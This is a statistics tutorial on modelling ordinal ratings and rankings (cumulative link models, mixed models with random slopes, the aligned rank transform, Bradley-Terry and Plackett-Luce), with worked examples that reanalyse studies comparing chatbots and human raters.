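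In *Latent-variable modeling of ordinal outcomes in language data analysis*, Sönning, Krug and colleagues accept the criticism of averages but point out that they give simple and informative summaries, which more adequate methods often fail to do. An average rating is easy to report alongside the percentage of answers in each category, and the percentages will show whether the average is misleading.

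### The cumulative link model

A *cumulative link model* estimates the cut-points from the data instead of assuming equal steps. If *Y* is the rating, $\theta_j$ is the cut-point between categories *j* and *j* + 1, and $\beta_s$ is the effect of system *s*, then

$$P(Y \le j) = F(\theta_j - \beta_s)$$

where *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the hidden score around its mean. A higher $\beta_s$ moves the system's hidden scores up, so fewer of them fall below each cut-point. A scale with five categories has four cut-points. The probability of one category is the difference between two neighbouring cumulative probabilities.

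Analysts usually use either the normal distribution for *F*, which gives a *probit* link, or the logistic distribution, $F(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which gives a *logit* link. The hidden scale has no natural units, so they also have to fix its origin and spread, often by setting one system's effect to zero and using the standard form of the distribution.

Suppose the cut-points are −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5, with a logit link, and the first system has an effect of 0. The probability of a 1 is then *F*(−2) = 0.12. The probability of a 1 or a 2 is *F*(−0.5) = 0.38, which leaves 0.26 for a 2. If the second system has an effect of 0.8, its probability of a 1 is *F*(−2.8) = 0.06. The full results are:

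| System effect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 2.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 3.33 |

With a logit link, the effect can be expressed as a ratio of *odds*, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds of a 4 or a 5 are 0.27/0.73 = 0.37 for the first system and 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 for the second. The second system's odds are $e^{0.8}$, or 2.2, times the first's, and this ratio is the same for the odds of a 5, of at least a 3 and of at least a 2.

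An odds ratio of 2.2 means that the odds of a higher rating are multiplied by 2.2, not the probability. The probability of at least a 2 rises only from 0.88 to 0.94. Syiem and Velloso confuse the two when they explain how to report an odds ratio of 0.303 as "70% less likely". An odds ratio of 0.303 would lower a probability of 50% to 23%, a fall of just over half.

A cumulative link model uses only the order of the categories, so recoding a 5 as a 10 doesn't change the results. It therefore avoids the subtraction of ordinal codes that Kornbrot objects to. But it needs the individual ratings, because an average of three surgeons' scores is no longer one of the original categories. Syiem and Velloso had to leave out one study's weighted scores for a similar reason. They also warn that the software can fail to find a solution when a scale has very many levels, such as a slider from 0 to 100.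 The 24 scores in this report's worked data take 20 different values, so the model would need 19 cut-points.

The model's advantage over averages depends on how the ratings are distributed. With the cut-points above, independent ratings and a small true effect, a *t*-test needs only about 2% more ratings to match the model's power. If the hidden scores were 3 units higher, so that 62% of ratings were 5s, the *t*-test would need about 13% more.

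*What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) reports a much larger gain from ordinal models. Howcroft and Rieser fitted ordinal models to human ratings of computer-generated text and used these to simulate experiments comparing two systems, with 100 experiments for each setting. They analysed each experiment with both a linear mixed model and an ordinal one. The ordinal model always had more power, and with 50 texts per system it did about as well as the linear model with 100 texts per system.

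The simulations may overstate the ordinal model's advantage. Howcroft and Rieser generated the data from an ordinal model, which favours that type of analysis. Every setting also included a true difference, so the results don't show how often either model gives a false positive. The linear model's p-values allowed for the limited number of raters, while the ordinal model's relied on a large-sample approximation. The ordinal model may therefore have detected more differences partly because its test rejects the null hypothesis too readily.

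### The proportional odds assumption

The worked example gives the same odds ratio at every cut-point because the model has only one effect for each system. This *proportional odds* assumption means that changing the system moves the whole hidden distribution up or down without stretching it, so the higher system is more likely to be rated above any cut-point. The standard model therefore can't represent a system that gets both more 1s and more 5s than another.

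The film ratings violate this assumption. The odds ratio for the first film compared with the second is 0.56 for at least two stars, 0.54 for at least three, 0.81 for at least four and 1.24 for five. A single odds ratio would fall between these figures and hide that the first film has both more one-star and more five-star ratings.

Calculating the odds ratio at each cut-point is a good first check. The Brant test is a formal version, which fits a separate yes-or-no regression at each cut-point and tests whether the effects differ. Like any test, it may miss a serious violation in a small study or detect a trivial one in a large study. It is also designed for independent ratings. For linked ratings, an analyst can fit the model with and without the assumption that effects are equal across cut-points and compare the two.

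If the assumption fails, the analyst can relax it in several ways. One is to let each system have its own spread, $\sigma_s$, as Kruschke did for the films:

$$P(Y \le j) = F\left(\frac{\theta_j - \beta_s}{\sigma_s}\right)$$

A model that lets the spread of ratings differ between systems suits an erratic system, and the estimated spread is also informative. A *partial proportional odds* model lets the system effect differ between cut-points, but it needs more data because comparing three systems on a five-point scale then requires eight effects instead of two. R's ordinal package has options for both. If only one threshold matters, such as whether an answer is good enough to show a patient, it is simpler to analyse the proportion of answers above it.

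Relaxing the assumption doesn't remove the trade-off that Lumley describes. If the odds ratios differ in direction, the researcher should report them separately or explain why one summary matters most.

### Analyses of ratings at CHI 2024

Syiem and Velloso's review of CHI papers found that few researchers in human-computer interaction use these models. It also found that, excluding regression models and unspecified follow-up tests, 319 of the 527 tests in the 94 papers assume equal steps between ratings.

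Almost half of those 319 were rank-based methods, which many researchers use to avoid the assumption. They included all 61 signed-rank tests, because the signed-rank test subtracts one rating from another before ranking the differences. It was also the most common follow-up to the Friedman test, so many studies avoided the assumption in the omnibus test and then made it in the pairwise comparisons. The Conover and Nemenyi tests avoid this inconsistency, as Syiem and Velloso point out, and so does the sign test.

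They then reanalysed two published studies with cumulative link models. The first study had compared four ways of learning to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality, each with a separate group of participants. The original ANOVAs showed no significant differences in perceived usefulness or on any of nine workload scales. The new models also showed no significant difference in usefulness, but they showed that people who had watched an avatar of themselves reported significantly less physical demand (p = 0.019) and more stress (p = 0.037) than people who had practised actively.

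This is weak evidence that ANOVA had missed something. Each model compared three groups with the active one, so nine workload scales gave 27 comparisons. If the groups didn't differ at all, about 1.4 of these would be significant by chance. Syiem and Velloso found two among the scales whose results they report as differing from the original analysis. They didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and Holm's method would raise the smaller p-value to about 0.5. The ANOVAs also tested something different, namely whether any of the four groups differed. For physical demand, a Kruskal-Wallis test of the same two groups was not significant either.

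In the second study, 30 people exercised at home in front of a screen whose height was fixed, adjusted by hand or adjusted automatically. In the cumulative link mixed model, physical demand was higher with manual than with automatic adjustment (p = 0.008), but did not differ significantly between fixed and automatic. The original study had analysed weighted workload scores, so the results aren't directly comparable. Syiem and Velloso could reproduce the original study's Friedman p-values but not its significant signed-rank results, perhaps because it didn't report which correction it had used.

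### The aligned rank transform

The Friedman test handles only one factor. Researchers who cross systems with a second factor, such as question difficulty, often want to test the effect of each factor and their *interaction*, that is, whether the difference between systems depends on difficulty. Many use the *aligned rank transform* (ART). ART accounts for 93 of the 319 tests in the CHI sample that assume equal steps.

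To test the difference between systems, ART works as follows:

1. Subtract from each rating the average for its combination of system and difficulty.
2. Add back the estimated effect of the system, which is its average minus the overall average.
3. Rank all the resulting values together.
4. Run an ANOVA on the ranks, and use only its result for the system.

The analyst repeats the procedure for difficulty and for the interaction, each time adding back the effect being tested. This is meant to remove the other effects before ranking so that they don't distort the test.

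With ratings, this can give badly wrong results because it separates scores that were tied. Suppose two systems, A and B, each get 100 independent ratings at each of three difficulty levels, and every rating is a 4 or a 5. A gets one 4 on the easy questions, five on the medium ones and twelve on the hard ones. B gets two, six and ten. Each system has 18 fours and 282 fives, so their averages are identical.

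| Difficulty | Fours for A | Fours for B | Aligned value of a 5 for A | Aligned value of a 5 for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 5 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Hard | 12 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The 564 fives now have six different values and take up ranks 37 to 600. On easy questions, all of B's fives rank above all of A's because B got one more 4. Most ratings within each group still share one rank, so the ANOVA's estimate of noise is small compared with the gaps between groups, and it gives F = 20.8 for the difference between systems, with p below 0.0001. An ordinary ANOVA on the ratings gives F = 0.

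Tsandilas and Casiez show the same problem with a simulated study in *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*. Twelve people used three techniques on tasks of four levels of difficulty and rated their own efficiency from 1 to 5. The ratings came from a population in which neither technique nor difficulty had any effect.

| Method | Technique, p | Difficulty, p |
|---|---|---|
| ART | 0.00016 | 0.0011 |
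| Ordinary ANOVA | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| Friedman, after averaging over the other factor | 0.24 | 0.83 |

Tsandilas and Casiez also ran a large series of simulations. ART gave too many false positives on scales with 5, 7 and 11 levels, and the problem grew with the sample size. It worked as intended only for continuous data with equal variances, a linear model and no missing values. With ordinal ratings it was often much worse than ordinary ANOVA, which it is meant to improve on.

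Earlier simulations had found ART robust, which helps to explain its popularity. However, Lüpsen warned in 2017 and 2018 that it failed with ordinal and skewed data. Tsandilas and Casiez conclude that researchers should stop using ART, and they recommend linear models and their generalizations, including the cumulative link model. For researchers who want a rank method, Tsandilas and Casiez suggest the *inverse normal transformation*, which replaces ranks with the corresponding values from a normal distribution, though it too can produce false positives in some situations.

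Interactions are hard to interpret with any method when both factors have real effects. Suppose a new system raises the hidden score by 0.8 on both hard and easy questions, and hidden scores are 3 units higher on easy questions. With the cut-points from the earlier example, the average rating rises from 2.85 to 3.33 on hard questions but only from 4.47 to 4.71 on easy ones, where ratings have less room to rise. A linear model would show the new system helping about twice as much on hard questions, while a cumulative link model would show no interaction. Both results are accurate on their own scale, so researchers who report such an interaction should say whether it concerns average ratings or hidden scores.

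## Mixed models with raters and items as random effects

The cumulative link model in the previous section treats every rating as independent. A mixed model adds random effects for raters and items to account for the correlation between ratings that share a rater or an item.

### Building the model

The worked data need only a simple version, because each rater gave each system one score. Rater *r*'s score for system *s* is

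$$Y_{rs} = \beta_s + a_r + e_{rs}$$

where $\beta_s$ is the system's mean. It is a *fixed effect* because the researcher chose these three systems and wants to compare them. The rater's leniency, $a_r$, is a *random intercept*, which raises or lowers all of that rater's scores by the same amount. The model treats the intercepts as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its standard deviation. In the worked data this is 7.4 points, compared with 4.1 for the remaining noise.

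Rater 4's mean is 11.9 points below the overall mean, but the model estimates that this rater is 10.8 points more severe than average. The model pulls the estimate towards zero because part of such a low mean is probably due to chance. This is called *partial pooling*, and its effect is stronger for raters who gave fewer scores.

When raters judge several items, the model also needs a random intercept for each item's difficulty, $b_i$. *Random slopes* then let the difference between systems vary from rater to rater and from item to item. For ordinal ratings with cut-points $\theta_j$, the full model is

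$$P(Y_{ris} \le j) = F(\theta_j - \eta_{ris}), \qquad \eta_{ris} = \beta_s + a_r + b_i + c_{rs} + d_{is}$$

where $c_{rs}$ is the slope for the rater and $d_{is}$ the slope for the item. With system A as the reference, $\beta$, *c* and *d* are all zero for A, so $c_{rB}$ is how far rater *r*'s preference for B over A departs from the average preference.

For a yes/no outcome, such as whether an answer is safe, one intercept $\alpha$ replaces the cut-points:

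$$\log\frac{P(\text{safe})}{1-P(\text{safe})} = \alpha + \beta_s + a_r + b_i + c_{rs} + d_{is}$$

This is a *generalized linear mixed model*, or GLMM. In R, the ordinal package fits the first model and the lme4 package the second:

```
clmm(rating ~ system + (1 + system | rater) + (1 + system | item), data = d)

glmer(safe ~ system + (1 + system | rater) + (1 + system | item),
      data = d, family = binomial)
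```

The 1 in each bracket stands for the intercept and "system" for the slopes. Writing `(1 | rater)` instead would leave out the rater slopes.

### Why intercepts are not enough

A random intercept for raters accounts for leniency, which cancels anyway when the same raters compare two systems. It doesn't account for a rater's preference for one system, so a model with only random intercepts treats that preference as independent noise in each rating.

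In the earlier example with 5 raters and 10 questions, the true variance of the average difference between two systems was 0.046, but treating all 50 rater-question pairs as independent gave an estimate of 0.02. A mixed model with only random intercepts for raters and questions gives about 0.018, so its false-positive rate is slightly above 20%. Even with these random effects, the model still treats the pairs as independent when it estimates the difference between systems.

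This problem does not arise in the worked example because each rater scored each system only once. A rater's preferences are then part of the noise term, which the model already uses to test the differences between systems. These preferences can't be separated from other noise, and lme4 will not fit random slopes for all three systems to these 24 scores.

Barr and colleagues imagine a journal submission on whether cats prefer tuna to liver, which reports p < .0001 from "a mixed effects model with random effects for cats and recipes". They note that an editor can't judge the result without knowing whether the model let preferences vary between cats. The same applies to papers that mention random effects for raters and questions without giving the formula.

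### How many slopes to include

Barr and colleagues recommend the *maximal model*, which includes every random slope the design allows and the correlations between the random effects. They found that models with only random intercepts could have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates, and that using the data to choose the slopes usually gained very little power.

In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argue that the maximal model reduces power too much. They simulated experiments that measured 50 people's response times to 20 items under two conditions. When the effect of the condition didn't vary between people or items, the maximal model had a 3.0% false-positive rate and 36.4% power to detect a true 25-millisecond difference. A model with only random intercepts had a 5.1% false-positive rate and 45.5% power.

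Most of that gap arises because the maximal model's test is stricter. If the analyst lowered the threshold of the intercept-only test until its false-positive rate was also 3.0%, its power would be only about 38%. The maximal model therefore uses the data almost as well, and an analyst could recover most of the lost power by finding the correct threshold through simulation.

Leaving out slopes that do exist can do much more damage. In the same design, if the effect varied between people and between items with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, the intercept-only model would give a false positive about 12% of the time. With a standard deviation of 120 milliseconds, the highest value Matuschek and colleagues simulated, the rate would be about 43%.

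They recommend starting with the maximal model and simplifying it one step at a time, rather than leaving slopes out as a rule. The simplification stops when the fit becomes significantly worse, using a threshold of 0.2 because 0.05 would remove too many useful terms. In their simulations, this procedure had more power than the maximal model when the slopes were small, and even at its worst, its false-positive rate was not much higher than the maximal model's.

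In comparisons of AI systems, random slopes are likely to be substantial because experts disagree about length and tone, and a chatbot can answer one question well and get the next one wrong. A sensible default is to include slopes for both raters and items and to simplify only when the data can't support them.

### Failed convergence and singular fits

Sometimes the software can't find a solution and warns that the model failed to converge. It may also report a *singular fit*, in which it estimates a variance as exactly zero or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argue in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* that the usual cause is a model too complex for the data, not a poor algorithm.

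With *k* systems, the full set of slopes and correlations takes *k*(*k* + 1)/2 parameters for raters and as many again for items. Three systems need 6 parameters for raters and 6 for items. Eight systems need 36 for each, far more than a handful of raters can support. A simpler formula is `(1 | rater) + (1 | rater:system)`, which needs two parameters for any number of systems. It still lets raters differ in which systems they prefer, but assumes that these preferences vary equally for every system.

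A model can also be too complex without any obvious sign of it. Bates and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 56 people followed spoken instructions about 32 items, with three factors of two levels each. The maximal model had 72 variance and correlation parameters. It converged after 39,004 iterations, and none of the estimates looked suspicious. But a principal components analysis, which looks for redundancy among the random effects, showed that four of the eight dimensions for people and five of the eight for items explained all the variation. Their final model kept only three of the original 16 variances, and their conclusions about the three experimental factors stayed the same.

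The order of simplification can affect the result, so researchers should choose it in advance. *Letter and word identification in the fovea and parafovea* dropped the correlations first, then the slopes for interactions, then the slopes with the smallest variances. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of rule learning in infants at many laboratories, specified the full order beforehand and kept the intercepts until last. An analyst who tries several models and reports the one with the smallest p-value for differences between the systems no longer controls the false-positive rate.

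### Too few raters

A small panel gives little information about how much raters vary. With three raters, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of rater leniency would run from about half to six times the estimate, even if we could observe each rater's leniency exactly. With eight raters, it would still run from about two-thirds to twice the estimate. A singular fit with three raters therefore doesn't show that raters agree about the systems.

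The tests also give too many false positives when there are few raters. For ordinal and yes/no models, the standard output in R compares each estimate with a normal distribution, as if its standard error were known exactly. If most of the uncertainty came from the preferences of five raters, the correct threshold would be about 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. Using 1.96 would give false positives about 12% of the time, and about 19% with three raters. For linear models, the Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger methods correct this by estimating the degrees of freedom.

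Another option is a Bayesian fit, in which the analyst gives each unknown quantity a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. The results then average over many possible values for the raters' standard deviation instead of relying on one estimate, which might be zero. The tutorial *Bayesian linear mixed models using Stan* (2015) uses a prior that makes correlations near 1 and −1 unlikely. For two random effects, the prior density is proportional to 1 − ρ², where ρ is their correlation.

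The tutorial uses flat priors for the standard deviations. These suit a small panel less well because they allow implausibly large values. With a standard deviation of only 1 on the log-odds scale, a rater one standard deviation more lenient than average has 2.7 times the average rater's odds of giving a higher rating. A prior that favours values below about 2 would be reasonable for most panels.

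Priors can't make up for having too few raters, however. Bates and colleagues warn that a model too complex for the data is still too complex with weak priors, even though the Bayesian software gives an answer. With three raters, that answer depends heavily on the prior, so researchers should report whether a different reasonable prior changes the conclusion. They can also treat the raters as fixed effects and limit the conclusion to those three.

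### An ordinal model without random effects

An analyst can avoid estimating random effects by fitting an ordinary cumulative link model with *cluster-robust* standard errors. These use the variation between whole clusters, such as all the ratings from one rater, so they allow for any correlation within a cluster.

Harrell tested this approach in simulated studies with 25 pairs of continuous scores and a correlation of 0.5 within pairs. In one set the scores were normally distributed. In the other they were log-normal, which gave them a long upper tail. These are the false-positive rates at the 5% level:

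| Scores | Paired *t*-test | Signed-rank test | Ordinal model, cluster-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Log-normal | 4.1% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

With normal scores, the ordinal model had almost as much power as the *t*-test. With log-normal scores, the *t*-test lost a lot of power and the signed-rank test lost a little. The ordinal model lost none because it uses only the order of the scores.

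Harrell also warns against the usual non-Bayesian ordinal models with random effects for paired data of this kind. In an earlier example, such a model's standard error was far too small, while a Bayesian version seemed to work well. Harrell blames the approximations the software uses to average over many random effects in small samples. Continuous scores are a hard case because nearly every score needs its own cut-point, so the warning may apply less to five-point ratings.

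Cluster-robust standard errors work best with many small clusters. The simulations had 25 clusters, and the method would be much less reliable with five surgeons who each rated 40 questions. The simplest version also handles only one kind of cluster, so an analyst who clusters by rater ignores the correlation between ratings of the same item.

### Tests, contrasts and predicted ratings

To test whether any systems differ, the analyst fits the model with and without the fixed effect of system, keeping the random effects the same. The *likelihood-ratio test* compares twice the difference in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. For the worked data, the statistic is 21.7 and p = 0.00002. An F test of the same linear model gives F = 20.2 on 2 and 14 degrees of freedom and p = 0.00008. The F test is exact if the model is correct, so the likelihood-ratio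 p-value is about four times too small with eight raters.

The analyst can then estimate the difference between each pair of systems and correct the p-values. R's emmeans package does both. For the worked data, the model gives these results:

| Pair | Difference | Uncorrected p | Holm | Tukey | Signed-rank test, Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 6.1 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.047 |
| B − C | 6.8 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.047 |
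| A − C | 12.9 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.023 |

*Tukey's correction* uses the distribution of the largest gap between the systems, as Nemenyi's test does for mean ranks. It also gives matching confidence intervals, which Holm's doesn't. The mixed model's p-values are smaller than those from the signed-rank tests partly because the model estimates the noise from all three systems together. This assumes the noise is similar for every pair of systems and every rater, which is doubtful for rater 6, whose scores were widely spread.

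The odds ratios from ordinal and yes/no mixed models need more care to interpret. Suppose half of the raters are strict and half are lenient. Strict raters call 20% of system B's answers safe and 50% of system A's, so A has four times the odds. Lenient raters call 80% of B's answers safe and 94% of A's, again four times the odds. Together, the raters call 50% of B's answers safe and 72% of A's, so the overall odds ratio is only 2.6.

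Both odds ratios are correct. The odds ratio of 4 comes from a mixed model and describes how switching systems changes the odds for a given rater. A table of all the ratings gives 2.6, as does a model without random effects. The gap between the two grows as raters or items vary more, so an odds ratio from a mixed model isn't directly comparable with one from a simple table.

Predicted probabilities are easier to understand, but the analyst has to average them over raters and items. In the example, a rater midway between strict and lenient on the log-odds scale would call 50% of B's answers and 80% of A's safe, but across all raters, 72% of A's answers would be called safe. Ordinal ratings have the same problem. With the cut-points of −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5 from the previous section, an average rater gives the first system a 5 about 8% of the time. If leniency has a standard deviation of 1.5,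 the share across all raters is 14%.

### Partial pooling instead of correction

The usual mixed model treats the systems as fixed effects, so its pairwise p-values need correction for multiple comparisons, just as other pairwise p-values do. Some statisticians argue that a mixed model makes these corrections largely unnecessary, but their argument applies only when the systems are random effects, written `(1 | system)`.

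With random system effects, the model pulls the systems' estimated means towards each other. In a balanced design like the worked data, it multiplies every difference between systems by 1 − 1/F, where F is the statistic for the overall test. If F is 1 or less, the model estimates no difference between systems. If F is 1.25, the differences shrink to a fifth of their size. In the worked data F is 20.2, so they shrink by only 5%, and A's lead over B falls from 6.1 to 5.8 points.

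When the systems hardly differ, the largest observed gaps are mostly due to chance, and they produce the false positives. Pooling shrinks these gaps strongly, while Holm's correction raises the p-values and leaves the estimates unchanged. When the systems clearly differ, pooling reduces power only slightly. It also gives better estimates on average, because a noisy study usually exaggerates the leading system's advantage.

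But pooling doesn't guarantee a limit on the family-wise error rate. Suppose nine of ten systems are equal and the tenth is ten standard errors worse. The tenth system raises F to about 11, so the differences among the nine equal systems shrink by only 9%. The chance that at least one of the 95% intervals for these differences excludes zero is still about one half. A model that allows for occasional outliers would handle this case better.

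The method also assumes that, before seeing the data, the researcher has no reason to expect any particular system to do better or worse than the others. That is reasonable for fifty variants of a prompt, but not for a new system, three weakened versions of it and a rival. Three or four systems also provide little information about how much systems vary, so the amount of pooling is very uncertain. Holm's correction is safer for comparing a few named chatbots.

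### When the mixed model and the Wilcoxon test disagree

For *Quality and Readability of ChatGPT and Gemini Responses to Patient Questions* (2026), Bal Avcı, Dağtaş and colleagues put 40 questions about isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in January 2025. Five dermatologists rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which chatbot had written them. The researchers ran both signed-rank tests, with Bonferroni's correction for five outcomes, and ordinal mixed models, with random intercepts for dermatologists and questions.

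| Outcome | ChatGPT mean | Gemini mean | Wilcoxon p, corrected | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.37 | 4.20 | 0.02 | 1.94 (1.28–2.94) |
| Clarity | 4.42 | 4.27 | 0.07 | 1.82 (1.19–2.76) |
| Completeness | 4.39 | 3.77 | < 0.001 | 5.88 (3.84–9.02) |
| Usefulness | 4.42 | 4.04 | < 0.001 | 3.74 (2.44–5.74) |
| Overall quality | 4.42 | 4.05 | < 0.001 | 3.55 (2.32–5.43) |

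The two methods disagree only about clarity. The study reports p < .001 for every odds ratio, but the confidence intervals correspond to p-values of about 0.005 for clarity and 0.002 for accuracy. Bal Avcı and colleagues corrected the Wilcoxon p-values but not those from the models. A Bonferroni correction would raise the model's p-value for clarity to about 0.03, so the methods would still disagree, but by less than the reported p-values suggest.

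The models provide less confirmation than the study suggests, because without random slopes they don't account for individual dermatologists' preferences for one chatbot over another. The Wilcoxon tests apparently used all 200 rater-question pairs, so they have the same problem. With the variances from the earlier example, the true standard errors for 5 raters and 40 questions would be about 2.3 times those the models give. ChatGPT's lead in completeness would fall from 8.1 standard errors to 3.5 and would probably remain significant. Its lead in clarity would fall from 2.8 to 1.2.

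Bal Avcı and colleagues also found no significant differences within any of five categories of question. Judging from the published means, each category contained between 3 and 12 questions, and each answer received one whole-number score. An exact signed-rank test with three or five questions can't give a p-value below 0.05 even before correction, so these results are almost no evidence about whether the chatbots differ. The category scores also don't match the overall scores. ChatGPT's mean accuracy is 4.00 across the 40 questions in the category table but 4.37 in the main results.

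### When a model's extra power is doubtful

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The reviews were split into 2,960 separate criticisms, and 45 scientists judged whether each one was correct, significant and well supported. The main analysis averaged the results for each reviewer within each paper and then used paired tests. As a check, Kim and colleagues fitted a GLMM to the individual judgments, with a random intercept for each paper.

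GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct 86.2% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper. The paired test gave p = 0.046 and the GLMM gave p < 0.001. Kim and colleagues say the GLMM's p-value is smaller because modelling criticisms individually gives the test more power.

Another explanation is that the GLMM overstates the evidence. It has no random slopes, so it assumes that GPT-5.2's disadvantage is the same on every paper, while the paired test allows it to vary. It also has no random effect for the individual criticism, so the 908 criticisms that two scientists judged count twice. The missing terms matter because three comparisons were significant in the GLMM but not in the paired tests. One was GPT-5.2's lead in correctness over the lowest-rated human, where p fell from 0.051 to just under 0.05.

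The standard errors look too small. The GLMM gives a standard error of 0.149 for the difference in log-odds between GPT-5.2 and the best human, while a two-by-two table of the same judgments, treated as independent, gives 0.186. The model's intercept has a standard error of 0.057, but the reported variation between papers implies at least 0.12 for a sample of 82. The fitting method, variational Bayes, is fast but often underestimates uncertainty, which may explain both figures. The paired tests are the better guide to the strength of the evidence, and they also show that GPT-5.2 was less often correct than the best human.

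### Missing ratings, answer length and several items per rater

Mixed models are most useful when the design doesn't suit a rank test. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, built a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 to explain readings from continuous glucose monitors to people with diabetes. Six clinicians each answered 24 questions, and the chatbot answered all 144. Three clinicians then rated each answer on six five-point scales, and no clinician rated their own answers.

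Every clinician therefore has missing ratings by design, which rules out an ordinary Friedman test on the individual ratings. A mixed model can use all 864 sets of ratings and adjust for how lenient each rater is. This works if whether a rating is missing depends only on information in the model, such as which clinician wrote the answer, but not if raters skip the answers they find worst.

Guo and colleagues used a linear mixed model with random intercepts for raters and patient cases. The chatbot scored 0.78 points higher than the clinicians on average, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.87. A signed-rank test on the 144 pairs of averaged scores also gave p < 0.001, with a median difference of 0.82.

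The interval is probably too narrow, because the model has no random slopes for raters. The clinicians correctly identified the source of an answer in 81% of their ratings, so a clinician's general attitude to AI could have affected many scores. But the difference would stay significant unless the standard deviation of the raters' preferences reached about three-quarters of a point, so the conclusion about these clinicians' answers looks fairly secure. It is less certain that the chatbot would beat clinicians in general, since only six wrote the answers.

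A model can also include *covariates*, other variables that might explain a difference in ratings. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73, so Guo and colleagues added word count and let its effect differ between the two sources. Neither word count nor its interaction with source was significant for overall quality. For empathy, longer answers from clinicians received lower ratings, while length had no significant effect for the chatbot.

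This is some evidence that the raters didn't simply reward length. But when one source's answers are almost three times as long as the other's, few are of similar length, so the model has to extrapolate. Length may also be part of what makes the chatbot better, if the extra words contain useful explanations. In that case, adjusting for length would show only how the two sources would compare if their answers were equally long. Asking both sources for answers of the same length would test this more directly.

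## Models for rankings and pairwise choices

Raters sometimes rank answers or pick the better of two instead of scoring them. The mixed models in the previous section suit ratings, but fitting them to ranks gives p-values that are too small.

### Why a rating model does not suit ranks

Each rater's ranks have the same sum, so in the worked data every rater has a mean rank of exactly 2. The estimated variance of a random intercept for raters is therefore zero, and the software reports a singular fit. The model then treats the 24 ranks as independent, although ranks from the same rater are negatively correlated, which a random intercept cannot represent because it allows only positive correlation.

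In the worked data, this raises the F statistic from 22.9 (the Iman-Davenport value) to 34.3. If three systems were interchangeable, the mixed model's overall test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 14% of the time. An ordinal mixed model has the same flaw. Models designed for rankings avoid it by treating each choice, or each whole ranking, as one outcome.

### The Bradley-Terry model

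The Bradley-Terry model describes choices between two systems. It gives each system *i* a positive *worth*, $\alpha_i$, and sets the probability that a rater prefers *i* to *j* at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i+\alpha_j}$$

A system with a worth of 3 therefore beats one with a worth of 1 in three comparisons out of four. The probabilities depend only on the ratios between worths. On the log scale, the model is a logistic regression in which the log-odds of preferring *i* to *j* are $\log\alpha_i - \log\alpha_j$.

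The eight rankings in the worked data contain 24 pairwise preferences. A beats B 7–1, B beats C 7–1 and A beats C 8–0, so A has 15 wins, B has 8 and C has 1. The fitted worths of A, B and C are about 65, 8 and 1.

Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) explain in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that the worths put the systems in the same order as their total wins if every system meets every other equally often. A system that a rater ranks *r*th out of *k* beats *k* − *r* others, so for complete rankings, ordering the systems by total wins is the same as ordering them by mean rank.

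Preferences taken from one ranking are not independent, because a rater who puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. If the systems are interchangeable, treating the preferences as independent makes the standard errors too small, because the calculated variance of the difference between two systems is only 3/(*k* + 1) of the true variance. With five systems, the calculated variance is half the true variance, and a test of one pair at the 5% level gives a false positive about 17% of the time.

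### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best system from the full set, then the best of those remaining, and so on. At each step, a system's chance of being picked is its worth divided by the total worth of the systems still available:

$$P(i_1 \succ i_2 \succ \dots \succ i_k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\alpha_{i_j}}{\alpha_{i_j}+\alpha_{i_{j+1}}+\dots+\alpha_{i_k}}$$

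Suppose A, B and C have worths of 3, 2 and 1. The rater picks A first with probability 3/6 = 1/2, and then prefers B to C with probability 2/3. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The other orders follow in the same way:

| Order | First choice | Second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/6 | 2/3 | 0.333 |
| A, C, B | 3/6 | 1/3 | 0.167 |
| B, A, C | 2/6 | 3/4 | 0.250 |
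| B, C, A | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0.083 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 | 3/5 | 0.100 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 | 2/5 | 0.067 |

A is above B in three of these orders, whose probabilities add up to 0.6. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same probability, 3/(3 + 2).

For the worked data, the fitted worths are about 58, 7 and 1. A likelihood-ratio test against equal worths gives a statistic of 16.6 on 2 degrees of freedom and p = 0.0003, although the chi-squared approximation is rough with eight raters.

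Small panels can also produce infinite estimates. If rater 1 had put A first like everyone else, A would never have lost, and its estimated worth would be infinite. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) describes a package, PlackettLuce, that prevents this by adding artificial comparisons with a hypothetical extra system. These comparisons also pull the estimates slightly towards each other.

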